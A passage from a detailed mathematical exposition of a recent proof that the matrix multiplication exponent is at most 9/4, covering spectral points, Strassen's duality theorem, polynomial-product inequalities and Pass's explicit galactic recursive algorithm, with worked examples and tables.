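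Since ⟨r⟩ is the direct sum of r copies of ⟨1⟩, every spectral point takes the value r on ⟨r⟩. Degeneration also cannot increase the value of a spectral point, because the overhead of making an approximate identity exact becomes negligible in high tensor powers.

On matrix multiplication tensors, three numbers determine φ completely. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the logarithms to base 2 of φ at ⟨1,1,2⟩, ⟨2,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩. Then

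φ(⟨n,m,k⟩) = n^(p₂) · m^(p₃) · k^(p₁).

For powers of 2, this follows from the product rule. For other sizes, we compare high powers. For example, 3¹² lies between 2¹⁹ and 2²⁰, so φ(⟨1,1,3⟩) lies between 2^(19p₁/12) and 2^(20p₁/12), and higher powers of 3 narrow the range to the single value 3^(p₁). Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1 because the three small tensors are nonzero and reduce to ⟨2⟩. The index i is the number of the leg with size 1, so p₁ belongs to ⟨1,1,2⟩, where two products share one left input.

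We write τ for p₁ + p₂ + p₃, so φ(⟨n,n,n⟩) = n^τ. The rank with left inputs as rows has (p₁, p₂, p₃) = (0,1,1), and the other two ranks have (1,0,1) and (1,1,0), so τ = 2 for all three.

### Strassen's duality theorem

Every spectral point φ gives a lower bound on ω. If r multiplications suffice for n-by-n matrices, then ⟨n,n,n⟩ ≤ ⟨r⟩, and applying φ gives n^τ ≤ r. Hence ω ≥ τ. The flattening ranks, for example, give ω ≥ 2.

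Strassen proved that these lower bounds miss nothing. By his duality theorem,

S ≲ T if and only if φ(S) ≤ φ(T) for every spectral point φ,

where S ≲ T means, as before, that high powers of S reduce to the same powers of T at a negligible extra cost per factor. It follows that ω is the largest value of τ at any spectral point.

To see how this yields an algorithm's exponent, suppose that τ ≤ 9/4 for every φ. Then

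φ(⟨16,16,16⟩) = 16^τ ≤ 16^(9/4) = 512 = φ(⟨512⟩)

for every φ, and the duality theorem gives ⟨16,16,16⟩ ≲ ⟨512⟩. The exponent is therefore at most log 512 / log 16 = 9/4.

The proof must work with an arbitrary spectral point φ, using only the four defining properties, because it is not known whether the explicit constructions give the whole spectrum. Besides the flattening ranks, Amanov and colleagues mention a family due to Strassen whose triples (p₁, p₂, p₃) fill the triangle between (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0). All of these spectral points have τ = 2.

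Wigderson and Zuiddam describe the theorem as a vast generalisation of linear programming duality, which can be explained simply in terms of prices. Suppose a market allows a few fixed exchanges, such as two apples for three pears. To find out whether a stock of goods can be turned into a certain basket, one can search through sequences of exchanges, or consider every price list on which no allowed exchange increases the value of what one holds. If the basket costs no more than the stock on every such list, some combination of exchanges produces it, at least when the quantities are large. Spectral points are price lists for tensors, with the additional condition that prices multiply when one problem is nested in another.

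This removes most of the bookkeeping from the search. A degeneration S ⊴ T becomes φ(S) ≤ φ(T), and nesting two identities means multiplying two inequalities. Catalysts cancel, because S ⊗ C ⊴ T ⊗ C gives φ(S)φ(C) ≤ φ(T)φ(C), and φ(C) is at least 1 for any nonzero tensor C. We no longer need to count rounds or decide what to do with leftover products. We still have to find how large τ can be when the values of φ at the polynomial products satisfy all the inequalities from interpolation, concavity and tripling.

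### Adding up products that share an input

Concavity and tripling produce partial direct sums, for which the definition of a spectral point provides no rule. The entropy inequality, which came from the separation step, fills this gap. Let T = T₁ ⊕₁ … ⊕₁ T_m, suppose that p₁ > 0, and write x_i for φ(T_i)^(1/p₁). Raising the entropy inequality to the power 1/p₁ gives

φ(T)^(1/p₁) ≥ e^(H(q)) · x₁^(q₁) ⋯ x_m^(q_m)

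for every choice of fractions q₁, …, q_m. With the best choice, which makes each q_i proportional to x_i, the right side equals x₁ + … + x_m, and so

φ(T)^(1/p₁) ≥ φ(T₁)^(1/p₁) + … + φ(T_m)^(1/p₁).

In the terminology of Amanov and colleagues, φ^(1/p₁) is superadditive on partial direct sums.

Equality holds for k copies of one tensor T. They form T ⊗ ⟨1,1,k⟩, which has the value k^(p₁)·φ(T), and raising this to the power 1/p₁ turns the factor k^(p₁) into k. If p₁ = 3/4, two equal products with a common left input together have 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68 times the value of one, whereas they would have twice the value if their inputs were separate. The same inequality holds with p₂ for products that share their right input and with p₃ for products that share their output.

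Superadditivity is already powerful without polynomials of growing length: applied to a tensor from Strassen's 1987 paper, it gives ω < 2.3212.

### Inequalities for polynomial products

For a fixed left length a, set g(b) = φ(P(a,b))^(1/p₁). The concavity degeneration starts from two copies of P(a,b), which contribute exactly 2g(b). It therefore gives

g(b+1) + g(b−1) ≤ 2g(b).

In other words, each increase g(b+1) − g(b) is at most as large as the one before it, so g is a concave function. This is where the degeneration gets its name. From the tripling degeneration we get

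2g(b) + φ(P′(a,b))^(1/p₁) ≤ g(3b+a−1),

where P′(a,b) is the middle product.

These inequalities are easiest to use when φ has the same value for all six orders of a tensor's legs. Then p₁, p₂ and p₃ are all equal to τ/3, a number we call p, and the middle product is worth as much as an ordinary one. The function F(a,b) = φ(P(a,b))^(1/p) satisfies

- F(a,b) = F(b,a) and F(1,b) = b,
- F(a,b+1) + F(a,b−1) ≤ 2F(a,b),
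- 3F(a,b) ≤ F(a,3b+a−1).

For P(2,2), two short steps now replace the repeated rounds and the catalyst. Since F(2,1) = 2, tripling gives F(2,4) ≥ 6. The value thus rises by at least 4 as the length goes from 1 to 4. By concavity, the first of the three increases is at least as large as their average, 4/3, so

F(2,2) ≥ 2 + 4/3 = 10/3.

Rounds with four copies of P(2,2) reach this ratio only in the limit. Interpolation gives φ(P(2,2)) ≤ 3, so (10/3)^p ≤ 3 and τ = 3p ≤ 3 log 3 / log(10/3), or about 2.737, as before.

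### How fast the values must grow

The same two steps work for all lengths. Between b and 3b + a − 1, the length increases by 2b + a − 1 and the value of F by at least 2F(a,b). The first increase is at least the average, and therefore

F(a,b+1) ≥ F(a,b) · (1 + 2/(2b+a−1)).

To get from P(n,n) to P(n+1,n+1), we lengthen one polynomial and then the other. The inequality with a = b = n covers the first step. For the second, we use F(n,n+1) = F(n+1,n) and apply the inequality with a = n + 1 and b = n. Together they give

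F(n+1,n+1) ≥ F(n,n) · (1 + 2/(3n−1)) · (1 + 2/(3n)).

Each step increases the value by a fraction of about 2/(3n), and the two steps together by about 4/(3n). A quantity that increases by the fraction x/n whenever n increases by 1 grows like n^x, so F(n,n) must grow at least like n^(4/3). Since φ(P(n,n)) = F(n,n)^p, interpolation gives

n^(4p/3) ≤ φ(P(n,n)) ≤ 2n − 1.

For large n, this is possible only if 4p/3 ≤ 1. Hence p ≤ 3/4 and τ = 3p ≤ 9/4.

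The number 4/3 comes from the tripling degeneration, which turns one product into three and uses 2b + a − 1 additional coefficients. When all lengths are close to n, we gain two products for about 3n coefficients, and this gain occurs once for each of the two polynomials. In general, if this argument guaranteed growth like n^x, it would prove ω ≤ 3/x.

The plain packing turns one product into two, a gain of one, and adds a + b − 1 coefficients. The growth rate is then about 1/(2n) per step, so x = 1, which gives only the trivial bound ω ≤ 3. The whole improvement from 3 to 9/4 therefore depends on the middle product in the gap. Proving ω = 2 this way would require x = 3/2, but longer chains of alternating ordinary and middle products do not raise x. For example, a chain of three ordinary and two middle products has a gain of four and adds 2(2b + a − 1) coefficients, the same rate as for tripling.

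Doğan and colleagues turn this special case into a complete proof. In place of spectral points, they use a numerical value of tensors whose definition already includes nesting a tensor in all six leg orders. The value is therefore always symmetric, and they prove superadditivity for it directly. Their argument leads to

a^(4/3) ≤ (2a−1)^(3/ω),

and comparing the growth of the two sides gives 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, or ω ≤ 9/4.

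### Spectral points without symmetry

A general spectral point may assign different values to the three legs, as the flattening ranks do. These points matter because ω is the largest τ over the whole spectrum, and Amanov and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a point with p₁ = p₂ = p₃ attains this maximum. The proof covers all cases by considering the six leg orders of P(n,n) together.

Reordering the legs of every tensor before applying a spectral point φ gives another spectral point, with p₁, p₂ and p₃ permuted. The middle product is the ordinary product with legs exchanged, so its value in one leg order equals the ordinary product's value in another. The six orders therefore form three pairs, one for each choice of the shared leg, and both orders in a pair have the same exponent pᵢ.

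For one pair with pᵢ > 0, let g(b) and h(b) be the two values of P(a,b), each raised to the power 1/pᵢ. Both functions are concave, and the tripling inequalities connect them:

- 2g(b) + h(b) ≤ g(3b+a−1)
- 2h(b) + g(b) ≤ h(3b+a−1)

Write D = 2b + a − 1 and S = g(b) + h(b). Over the next D steps, each function rises by at least S, so by concavity each rises by at least S/D in the first step. Multiplying the two new values gives

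g(b+1)·h(b+1) ≥ (g(b) + S/D)·(h(b) + S/D) = g(b)h(b) + S²/D + S²/D².

Because S² ≥ 4g(b)h(b), the right side is at least

g(b)h(b) · (1 + 2/D)².

The product of g and h thus grows at least as fast as it would if they were equal. When one function is much smaller than the other, its much larger relative increase makes up for the slower relative growth of the larger one.

Raising this to the power pᵢ turns g and h back into values of φ, and the product of these values grows by a factor of at least (1 + 2/D)^(2pᵢ). If pᵢ = 0, then 1/pᵢ is undefined, but the required factor is 1, so we only need φ not to decrease when a polynomial gets longer. This is true because the shorter product is a special case of the longer one.

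Now let G_n be the product of φ over all six leg orders of P(n,n). We again lengthen the two polynomials one after the other. Exchanging the first two legs turns P(n+1,n) into P(n,n+1), so in the product over all six orders both steps become increases of the second length, and the estimate for pairs applies. The left length a is n for one step and n + 1 for the other. Each of p₁, p₂ and p₃ occurs with an exponent of 2, which gives

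G_(n+1)/G_n ≥ [(1 + 2/(3n−1)) · (1 + 2/(3n))]^(2τ).

To multiply these inequalities for successive n, we define

B(n) = ((3n−1)/2) · ∏ (3k+1)/(3k), with k running from 1 to n − 1.

The factor in square brackets is ((3n+1)/(3n−1)) · ((3n+2)/(3n)). If we exchange the two numerators, the factors (3k+2)/(3k−1) for k = 1, …, n − 1 cancel one another except for (3n−1)/2, and the remaining factors form the product in B(n). Since G₁ = 1, the result is

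G_n ≥ B(n)^(2τ).

For a simpler bound, note that (3n−1)/2 ≥ n and that the cube of 1 + 1/(3k) is at least 1 + 1/k. The product in B(n) is therefore at least n^(1/3), so B(n) ≥ n^(4/3) and

G_n ≥ n^(8τ/3).

The exponent 8τ/3 is 4/3 times 2τ. The 4/3 is the growth exponent from the two lengths, and 2τ is the sum of the exponents pᵢ over all six leg orders.

The flattening ranks show that the inequality is not tight. With left inputs as rows, four of the six leg orders of P(n,n) have rank n and the other two have rank 2n − 1, so G_n = n⁴(2n−1)², which is about 4n⁶. Since τ = 2, the inequality only requires G_n to be at least n^(16/3).

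Interpolation limits each of the six values to 2n − 1, whatever the order of the legs. Combining both bounds, we obtain

n^(8τ/3) ≤ G_n ≤ (2n−1)⁶ < 64n⁶

for every n. If 8τ/3 were larger than 6, the left side would eventually exceed 64n⁶. Hence 8τ/3 ≤ 6, that is, τ ≤ 9/4. Since φ was arbitrary, Strassen's theorem gives ω ≤ 9/4.

The inequality for G_n also completes the plan that uses 18 nested copies of P(n,n), three in each leg order. The nest has value G_n³, which is at least n^(8τ), the value of a matrix product of side n⁸. Because this holds for every spectral point, the duality theorem shows that the nest yields that matrix product asymptotically.

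### Bounds from polynomials of fixed length

We can also stop at a fixed n and keep B(n) instead of the weaker n^(4/3). From B(n)^(2τ) ≤ (2n−1)⁶, Amanov and colleagues obtain

ω ≤ 3 log(2n−1) / log B(n)

for every n ≥ 2. Evaluating this formula gives the following bounds:

| Polynomial length n | Multiplications 2n − 1 | B(n), rounded | Bound on ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.33 | 2.737 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.22 | 2.641 |
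| 5 | 9 | 13.1 | 2.562 |
| 10 | 19 | 34.6 | 2.493 |
| 100 | 199 | 776 | 2.386 |
| 190 | 379 | 1,830 | 2.3711 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 | 16,800 | 2.344 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,999,999 | 168,000,000 | 2.298 |

The first row is the P(2,2) example again, with B(2) = 10/3. The most recent laser-method record that Pass lists is 2.371177. The formula gives about 2.37122 at n = 189 and about 2.37111 at n = 190, so polynomials of length 190 are enough to beat this record. The simpler estimate n^(4/3) needs a length of about 390,000 because it drops a constant factor. For large n, B(n) is about 1.68·n^(4/3).

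After that, the bound approaches 9/4 slowly, with the gap shrinking roughly like 0.68/ln n, so n must exceed 10²⁹ before the bound is within 0.01 of 9/4. Here n is the length of the polynomials at the start of the argument. A resulting algorithm would apply to matrices much larger than n, because the separation step and the duality theorem both rely on high tensor powers.

### Why the proof contains no algorithm

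Interpolation, concavity, tripling and the separation step all have explicit formulas, but the proof compares numbers for only one spectral point at a time. The best way to use the identities can differ between points, and the proof does not combine them into a method for multiplying matrices.

In high powers of the partial direct sum ⟨9,1,1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1,9,1⟩, the terms that contribute most to the superadditivity inequality are those in which the two summands occur in proportion to x₁ and x₂. For the rank with right inputs as rows, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 9, so the first summand makes up a tenth of the factors in these terms. With outputs as rows, x₁ = 9 and x₂ = 1, so it makes up nine tenths. The proof uses the inequality for both points without choosing a single proportion, but an algorithm has to select specific terms.

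Strassen's theorem closes this gap, but it proves only that a suitable reduction exists. If S ≲ T were false, the theorem says that some spectral point would give S a larger value than T. The standard proof obtains this point with Zorn's lemma, which guarantees that certain maximal objects exist without constructing them. OpenAI's inequalities show that no spectral point can have τ > 9/4, so the desired reduction exists. They do not determine its linear maps, or even how high a tensor power it needs.

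Even so, for every δ > 0, there must be a finite identity that multiplies v-by-v matrices using r multiplications, for some v and r with log r / log v below 9/4 + δ. Over a finite field, testing every possible scheme for v = 2, then for v = 3, and so on would eventually find such an identity, but the proof gives no limit on how long this would take. Xie lists "existence instead of construction" among the patterns that recur across OpenAI's release.

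The underlying identities do not require this approach. According to Amanov and colleagues, the hand calculation for P(2,2) extends to explicit combinations for longer polynomials, with bounds that tend to 9/4.

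## An explicit recursive algorithm

Shpilka's exposition (Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity) and Pass's constructive proof both contain explicit algorithms. Pass proves that for every γ > 0, a recursive algorithm multiplies n-by-n integer matrices with at most C·n^(9/4+γ) integer operations, where C depends only on γ.

Pass's algorithm has the same form as Strassen's. It uses a fixed identity to multiply v-by-v matrices with r products, where log r / log v is below 9/4 + γ, and applies the identity recursively to blocks to multiply matrices of any size. The hard part is finding the identity, which Pass builds from polynomial packings. An m-for-n packing computes m polynomial products from n others, using linear maps to encode the inputs and decode the results.

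### Computing c + 2 products from c

The tripling degeneration computes three short products from one long product, but the long product is more than three times as long as each short one. Pass generalises it to compute c + 2 products from c products that are only slightly longer than the results. As before, all the products share a left factor f of length a. We want the ordinary products of f with c + 1 polynomials p_1, …, p_(c+1) of length b, and the middle product of f with a polynomial q of length a + b − 1. In this section the polynomials are in the variable z, and we shift them by a whole number t.

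First leave q aside and encode neighbouring polynomials together as p_j − z^t·p_(j+1), for j = 1, …, c. Each p_j except the first and the last then occurs in two encodings with opposite signs. If we multiply all the encodings by f, shift the j-th result up by t(j − 1) positions and add everything up, the terms in between cancel, leaving

fp_1 − z^(ct)·fp_(c+1).

The first product ends at position a + b − 2 and the second begins at position ct. If ct ≥ a + 2b − 1, at least b positions between them are empty, just enough for a middle product. To fill them, cut q into c blocks q_1, …, q_c of t coefficients each, adding zeros at the end if necessary, and set

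e_j = p_j − z^t·p_(j+1) + ε·z^b·q_j.

The block occupies positions b to b + t − 1. These positions already exist in e_j, because the shifted polynomial z^t·p_(j+1) extends that far, so adding q does not make the encoded polynomials any longer. The shifted sum becomes

W = fp_1 + ε·z^b·fq − z^(ct)·fp_(c+1).

We can now decode the c products fe_1, …, fe_c in three steps:

1. Form W, and divide its coefficients at positions a + b − 1 to a + 2b − 2 by ε. This gives the middle product of f and q exactly.
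2. Read off the first a + b − 1 coefficients of W. As ε goes to 0, they become the coefficients of fp_1.
3. Subtract fe_1 from fp_1. What remains, up to terms with ε, is z^t·fp_2, and shifting it down by t positions gives fp_2. Subtracting fe_2 from this gives fp_3, and so on up to fp_(c+1).

For a = b = 2 and t = 1, the condition on ct requires c = 5, so five products of f with polynomials of length 3 yield seven results. Take f = 2 + 3z, q = 1 + 4z + 5z² and

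- p_1 = 1 + z, p_2 = 2 + z, p_3 = 1 + 2z,
- p_4 = 3 + z, p_5 = 1 + 3z, p_6 = 5 + 4z.

The blocks of q are the single coefficients 1, 4, 5, 0 and 0. The encodings and their products with f are as follows:

| j | e_j | fe_j |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − z + (ε − 1)z² | 2 + z + (2ε − 5)z² + (3ε − 3)z³ |
| 2 | 2 + (4ε − 2)z² | 4 + 6z + (8ε − 4)z² + (12ε − 6)z³ |
| 3 | 1 − z + (5ε − 1)z² | 2 + z + (10ε − 5)z² + (15ε − 3)z³ |
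| 4 | 3 − 3z² | 6 + 9z − 6z² − 9z³ |
| 5 | 1 − 2z − 4z² | 2 − z − 14z² − 12z³ |

Shifting the rows by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 positions and adding them gives

W = 2 + 5z + (3 + 2ε)z² + 11εz³ + 22εz⁴ + (15ε − 10)z⁵ − 23z⁶ − 12z⁷.

The coefficients of z³ and z⁴, divided by ε, are the middle product, 11 and 22. The first three coefficients tend to fp_1 = 2 + 5z + 3z². Subtracting fe_1 from the first three terms of W leaves

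4z + 8z² + (3 − 3ε)z³,

which tends to z times fp_2 = 4 + 8z + 3z². The remaining four products follow in the same way.

Each of the five products takes four multiplications, 20 in total, while computing the seven results separately would take 21. In general, the packing saves 2(a + b − 1) − ct multiplications, which is at most a − 1, the same as for tripling. Its advantage over tripling is that each source product is only t coefficients longer than the results.

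For t = 1 and c = a + 2b − 1, this packing makes explicit an inequality that OpenAI's proof obtains by combining concavity and tripling. By this inequality, lengthening one polynomial from b to b + 1 increases the value F(a,b) by a factor of at least 1 + 2/(2b + a − 1). The packing gives the same factor, (c + 2)/c, because c products of length b + 1 yield c + 2 products of length b. Pass's encoding spreads q evenly over c polynomials, whereas concavity averages over many lengths.

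### More variables, larger savings

Separating products that share an input can lose almost a factor of 2, which is more than saving one multiplication in 21 can offset. Pass therefore measures each packing by its compression rate, which is the number of multiplications that the results would take separately divided by the number that the source products take. In the example, the rate is 21/20. Nesting packings multiplies their rates, and Pass nests them by using polynomials in many variables.

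Exchanging the second and third legs turns ordinary products into middle products and vice versa, so it turns the packing into a dual packing. The dual packing computes c + 1 middle products and one ordinary product from c slightly longer middle products. The left factor stays the same throughout.

With two variables x and y, we can use the original packing in x and its dual in y. For c = 5, arrange 49 right factors in a table with seven rows and seven columns. The row determines which kind of product with f(x,y) we want in the variable x, and the column determines the kind in y:

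| | Six columns: middle in y | One column: ordinary in y |
|---|---|---|
| Six rows: ordinary in x | 36 products | 6 products |
| One row: middle in x | 6 products | 1 product |

Every column contains the six ordinary products and one middle product in x that the original packing requires, so encoding each column in x reduces the seven rows to five. Every row contains the six middle products and one ordinary product in y that the dual packing requires, so encoding each row in y reduces the seven columns to five. We then multiply the 25 encoded polynomials by f, decode in y and decode in x. The two encodings do not interfere, because the encoding in x acts the same way on every power of y.

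All 25 source products are ordinary in x and middle in y. The algorithm later computes these products by another packing of the same type, so the results we keep must have the same form as the sources. Of the 49 results, 36 have this form, and the one that is middle in x and ordinary in y has it after we rename the variables. We call these 37 products balanced, and Pass discards the other 12.

With 2d variables, using the original packing in d of them and the dual in the other d, we obtain (c + 2)^(2d) results from c^(2d) source products. A result is balanced if it is an ordinary product in exactly d variables and a middle product in the rest. To count the balanced results, let N_h be the number of ways to choose a middle product in exactly h of the first d variables. A balanced result then needs an ordinary product in exactly h of the last d variables, and there are again N_h ways to choose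 this, because the dual packing has the two kinds in reversed numbers. The total is therefore

N_0² + N_1² + … + N_d² ≥ (N_0 + N_1 + … + N_d)²/(d + 1) = (c + 2)^(2d)/(d + 1),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For c = 5 and d = 1, the sum is 6² + 1² = 37, and the inequality guarantees at least 24.5.

Keeping only balanced results thus reduces the number of results by at most a factor of d + 1. In the example with d = 1, this loss outweighs the gain. The 25 source products take 16 multiplications each, 400 in total, while computing the 37 balanced results separately would take only 333. But the gain grows exponentially with d, and the loss only linearly. For these lengths, the compression rate is at least 1.05^(2d)/(d + 1). This bound exceeds 1 from d = 38 on and is about 171 for d = 100.

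### Giving each result its own left factor

The balanced results still share the left factor f. They are middle products in different variables, so they need different renamings to take the same form. Renaming also changes the left factor, so we must first make the left factors independent. Pass does this with an interpolation close to Lü's.

Let u = c^(2d) be the number of source products and w the number of balanced results, which Pass takes to be (c + 2)^(2d)/(d + 1), rounded up. We want w products with unrelated left factors f_1, …, f_w. Each f_i should multiply a whole row of w right factors g_(i,0), …, g_(i,w−1). We choose polynomials in a new variable s, of degree at most w − 1, such that

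- f(s) takes the value f_i at s = i,
- g_i(s) takes the value g_(i,j) at s = i + εj.

For fixed i, the points i + εj are all different, so we can give g_i a separate value g_(i,j) at each one. As ε goes to 0, the points all approach i, where f takes the value f_i, so the product f(s)·g_i(s) at s = i + εj tends to f_i·g_(i,j).

As in Lü's version, 2w − 1 values of s are enough to recover all the polynomials f(s)·g_i(s). For each value, one application of the packing computes the w products, which share the left factor f(s). (Because the points i + εj lie so close together, g_i contains powers of 1/ε, which could magnify the packing's own errors. Pass prevents this by replacing the packing's parameter with ε^w.)

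Within one application, the u source products also share their left factor, so we can write their right factors side by side as one row of u entries. The result is a packing of

- w independent products, each with a row of w entries on the right,
- from 2w − 1 products of slightly longer polynomials, each with a row of u entries on the right.

The number of products grows by a factor of less than 2, while the rows become shorter by a factor of w/u. This second factor is about ((c + 2)/c)^(2d)/(d + 1), which grows without bound as d increases.

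According to Pass, OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the points i + εj after he prompted it to prove the result using Reed–Muller decoding, a technique from coding theory that recovers values of a polynomial from its values at other points. Pass also used Codex extensively to study OpenAI's preprint, learn about the problem and explore candidate constructions. He describes the main ideas behind the constructions and abstractions as his own, but says he wrote and revised most of the text with Codex through detailed, repeated prompts. Anthropic's Claude gave feedback on the manuscript.

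### A round of the recursion

So far, only the rows on the right have become shorter, which reduces the number of columns in the product. Exchanging the two inputs in the packing gives a version that reduces the number of rows, and exchanging the left input with the output gives one that reduces the inner dimension, which the two factors share. Nesting the three versions reduces all three dimensions. The nested algorithm computes w³ products of polynomials whose coefficients are square matrices of side w, using at most (2w)³ = 8w³ products of longer polynomials whose coefficients are square matrices of side u.

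The polynomials now have 6d variables. Pass writes Q_(a,b) for the resulting kind of product, which nests 6d polynomial products of type P(a,b), d in each of the six leg orders.

Each use of this packing reduces the matrices but lengthens the polynomials from b to b + t, while a stays the same. If a stayed fixed throughout the recursion, the saving would eventually disappear. To lengthen both polynomials, Pass uses the symmetry of Q_(a,b). Exchanging a and b in an ordinary product is the same as exchanging its two inputs. Since Q_(a,b) contains all leg orders equally often, exchanging a and b only changes the order of its factors, which amounts to renaming variables. Starting from two polynomials of length L, a round therefore has three steps:

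1. Apply the packing to reduce Q_(L,L) to Q_(L,L+t).
2. Rename variables to turn Q_(L,L+t) into Q_(L+t,L).
3. Apply the packing again to reduce Q_(L+t,L) to Q_(L+t,L+t).

Each of the two applications multiplies the number of products by 8, so together they multiply it by 64. They also reduce the side of the coefficient matrices by a factor of Λ = ⌊w/u⌋².

If the polynomials did not get longer, a round would be far better than any matrix multiplication algorithm can be. Each round multiplies the work by 64, while Λ can be made arbitrarily large, so the exponent log 64 / log Λ would approach 0. The exponent does not approach 0 because the longer polynomials require extra work, which we do only at the end.

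How much longer they become depends on the condition ct ≥ a + 2b − 1. The second application is the more demanding one, because it has a = L + t and b = L. It requires ct ≥ 3L + t − 1, or (c − 1)t ≥ 3L − 1, so Pass takes t to be (3L − 1)/(c − 1), rounded up. The length therefore grows by a factor of about

ρ = 1 + 3/(c − 1)

in every round. With c = 10, for example, the lengths are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 15 and so on, and eventually grow by a third each time. The shift t grows along with the polynomials, but c, d, u, w and Λ stay the same, so every round follows the same pattern.

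### Evaluating what is left

A polynomial of length 1 is a constant, so Q_(1,1) with matrix coefficients is ordinary matrix multiplication. The construction starts there, with w³ products of matrices of side

v = w²·Λ^k,

and applies k rounds. This leaves 64^k·w³ polynomial products. Their coefficients are matrices of side w², and their polynomials have some length L_k in each of the 6d variables.

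We now compute these products directly. Interpolation takes 2L_k − 1 points for each variable, or (2L_k − 1)^(6d) points in total. At each point, the school method multiplies two matrices of side w² with w⁶ multiplications. The whole computation takes

64^k · w⁹ · (2L_k − 1)^(6d)

multiplications. Since L_k is at most a constant times ρ^k, this is at most C·(64ρ^(6d))^k, where C does not depend on k.

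The calculation yields w³ matrix products, and Pass simply keeps one of them and discards the rest. Even with this waste, the number of multiplications is below v^τ for large k as soon as

64ρ^(6d) < Λ^τ.

The left side is the computation required for one more round, and the right side is the factor by which a round increases v^τ. The constants C and w^(2τ) become negligible as k grows.

It remains to find the exponents τ for which the inequality can hold. For large d, the logarithm of the left side is about 6d·log ρ. The logarithm of Λ is about 4d·log((c + 2)/c), because the packing has 2d variables in each application and a round applies it twice. The factor of 64 and the loss of d + 1 disappear in the limit. For a given c, the construction therefore reaches every exponent above

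(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Results per packing | Growth of lengths ρ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.691 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.75 | 2.495 |
| 10 | 12 | 1.333 | 2.367 |
| 20 | 22 | 1.158 | 2.307 |
| 100 | 102 | 1.030 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 1.003 | 2.251 |

At c = 2 the construction does no better than the schoolbook method. It beats Strassen's exponent from c = 3 on and the laser method's from c = 10 on. For large c, the two logarithms are close to 3/c and 2/c, so their ratio tends to 3/2 and the threshold tends to (3/2)·(3/2) = 9/4. The threshold exceeds this limit by about 1.1/c.

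One factor of 3/2 comes from the polynomial packing, which gains two results but requires about 3L additional coefficients. The other comes from the arrangement of the recursion. Each round lengthens the polynomials in 6d variables, but only 2d of these contribute to each matrix dimension per application, or 4d per round.

Pass notes that the recursion would also work with other families of products that have the same symmetries. Suppose that products of length L take about L^κ multiplications, and that a packing computes m of them from n while the lengths grow by a factor of ρ. The threshold is then

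3κ·log ρ / (2·log(m/n)).

Polynomial products have κ = 1. To reach exponents close to 2, κ·log ρ / log(m/n) would have to approach 4/3 instead of 3/2, which OpenAI's lower bound now rules out. According to *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, Gasarch had considered that 2.25 might be optimal, but never that someone would prove it.

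### Integer arithmetic

The identity still contains ε, and its linear maps contain fractions. After enough nesting, Bini's interpolation argument removes ε and leaves an exponent below τ.

The resulting identity has rational coefficients. Multiplying the linear maps by their common denominators makes all coefficients integers, but the identity then gives Δ·AB instead of AB, for some fixed positive integer Δ. For example, leaving out the division in the earlier identity (q(1) − q(−1))/2 = x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ gives Δ = 2. For integer inputs, the output is always divisible by Δ, so AB can be recovered without fractions.

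Block recursion extends the identity to n-by-n integer matrices as in Strassen's algorithm, but also divides every entry of the result by Δ at each level. Like the additions, these divisions take a number of operations proportional to the number of entries, so they do not affect the exponent. Choosing τ = 9/4 + γ proves Pass's theorem.

Pass shows that the integers in the algorithm stay short. This matters because one operation on very large integers can combine many small calculations, which would make a count of integer operations misleading. Each level of the recursion adds only a constant number of bits, and there are about log n levels, so inputs with B bits lead to integers with at most a constant times (B + log n) bits. The number of bit operations is therefore of order n^(9/4+γ) times the number needed to multiply two integers of that length.

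### How large the matrices have to be

We can also use the condition 64ρ^(6d) < Λ^τ to find how large the identity must be to beat the laser method. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) gives the latest laser-method bound, 2.37115924, so we set τ = 2.3712.

The smallest suitable c is 10, but its threshold of 2.367 is so close to τ that d would have to be about 15,700. The required d is much smaller for c = 20, where the condition first holds at d = 1,607. The numbers in the construction then have the following sizes:

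| Quantity | Meaning | Decimal digits |
|---|---|---|
| w | Results per packing, and length of their rows | 4,312 |
| w/u | Reduction in matrix side per application | 130 |
| Λ | Reduction in matrix side per round | 260 |
| ρ^(6d) | Growth in evaluation cost per round | 614 |

The polynomials have 6d = 9,642 variables. Since w/u is much smaller than w, almost all of the size of w is needed to make a modest relative saving possible.

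These parameters barely satisfy the condition, so each round gains only about 0.3 per cent over v^τ. The constant C is so large that offsetting it would take millions of rounds. A larger d makes each round more effective. For c = 20 and d = 3,700, a round gains a factor of about 10²⁰, and about 3,060 rounds are enough. The side v of the matrices in the identity then has about 1.9 million digits. Other choices of c and d reduce the number of digits only slightly, and removing ε makes the matrices even larger.

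These figures follow from the bounds in Pass's proof, which aims for simplicity rather than the smallest possible identity. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because of sizes like these. The term describes algorithms that are the fastest known for sufficiently large inputs but whose advantage begins far beyond any input that could exist. Using the identity on a matrix that fits into a computer would require padding it to a side length with well over a million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, has 81.

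A smaller γ requires a larger c, because the threshold exceeds 9/4 by about 1.1/c. The gain per variable then shrinks, so d must grow as well. Since γ is always positive, no single identity in Pass's family has an exponent of exactly 9/4.

OpenAI's non-constructive proof offers no smaller alternative, since, as Xie notes, it provides "no competitive finite matrix size". The laser method has the same practical problem. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) explains that the constant factor in a recursive algorithm grows with the square of the side of the algorithm's basic identity, so a modest increase in side can outweigh a slightly better exponent. For the asymptotically best algorithms known in 2024, that square exceeded the number of atoms in the visible universe.

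## How the proof departs from the laser method

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* that all improvements to the bound on ω in the forty years before OpenAI's release relied on the laser method. Like the proof of the 9/4 bound, the laser method starts from a tensor that is easy to compute and extracts matrix products from its high powers. The two methods are easiest to compare on the tensor for which Strassen invented the laser method in the mid-1980s. That tensor is a partial direct sum, so both methods apply to it.

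### Strassen's tensor

For a whole number q, the tensor is

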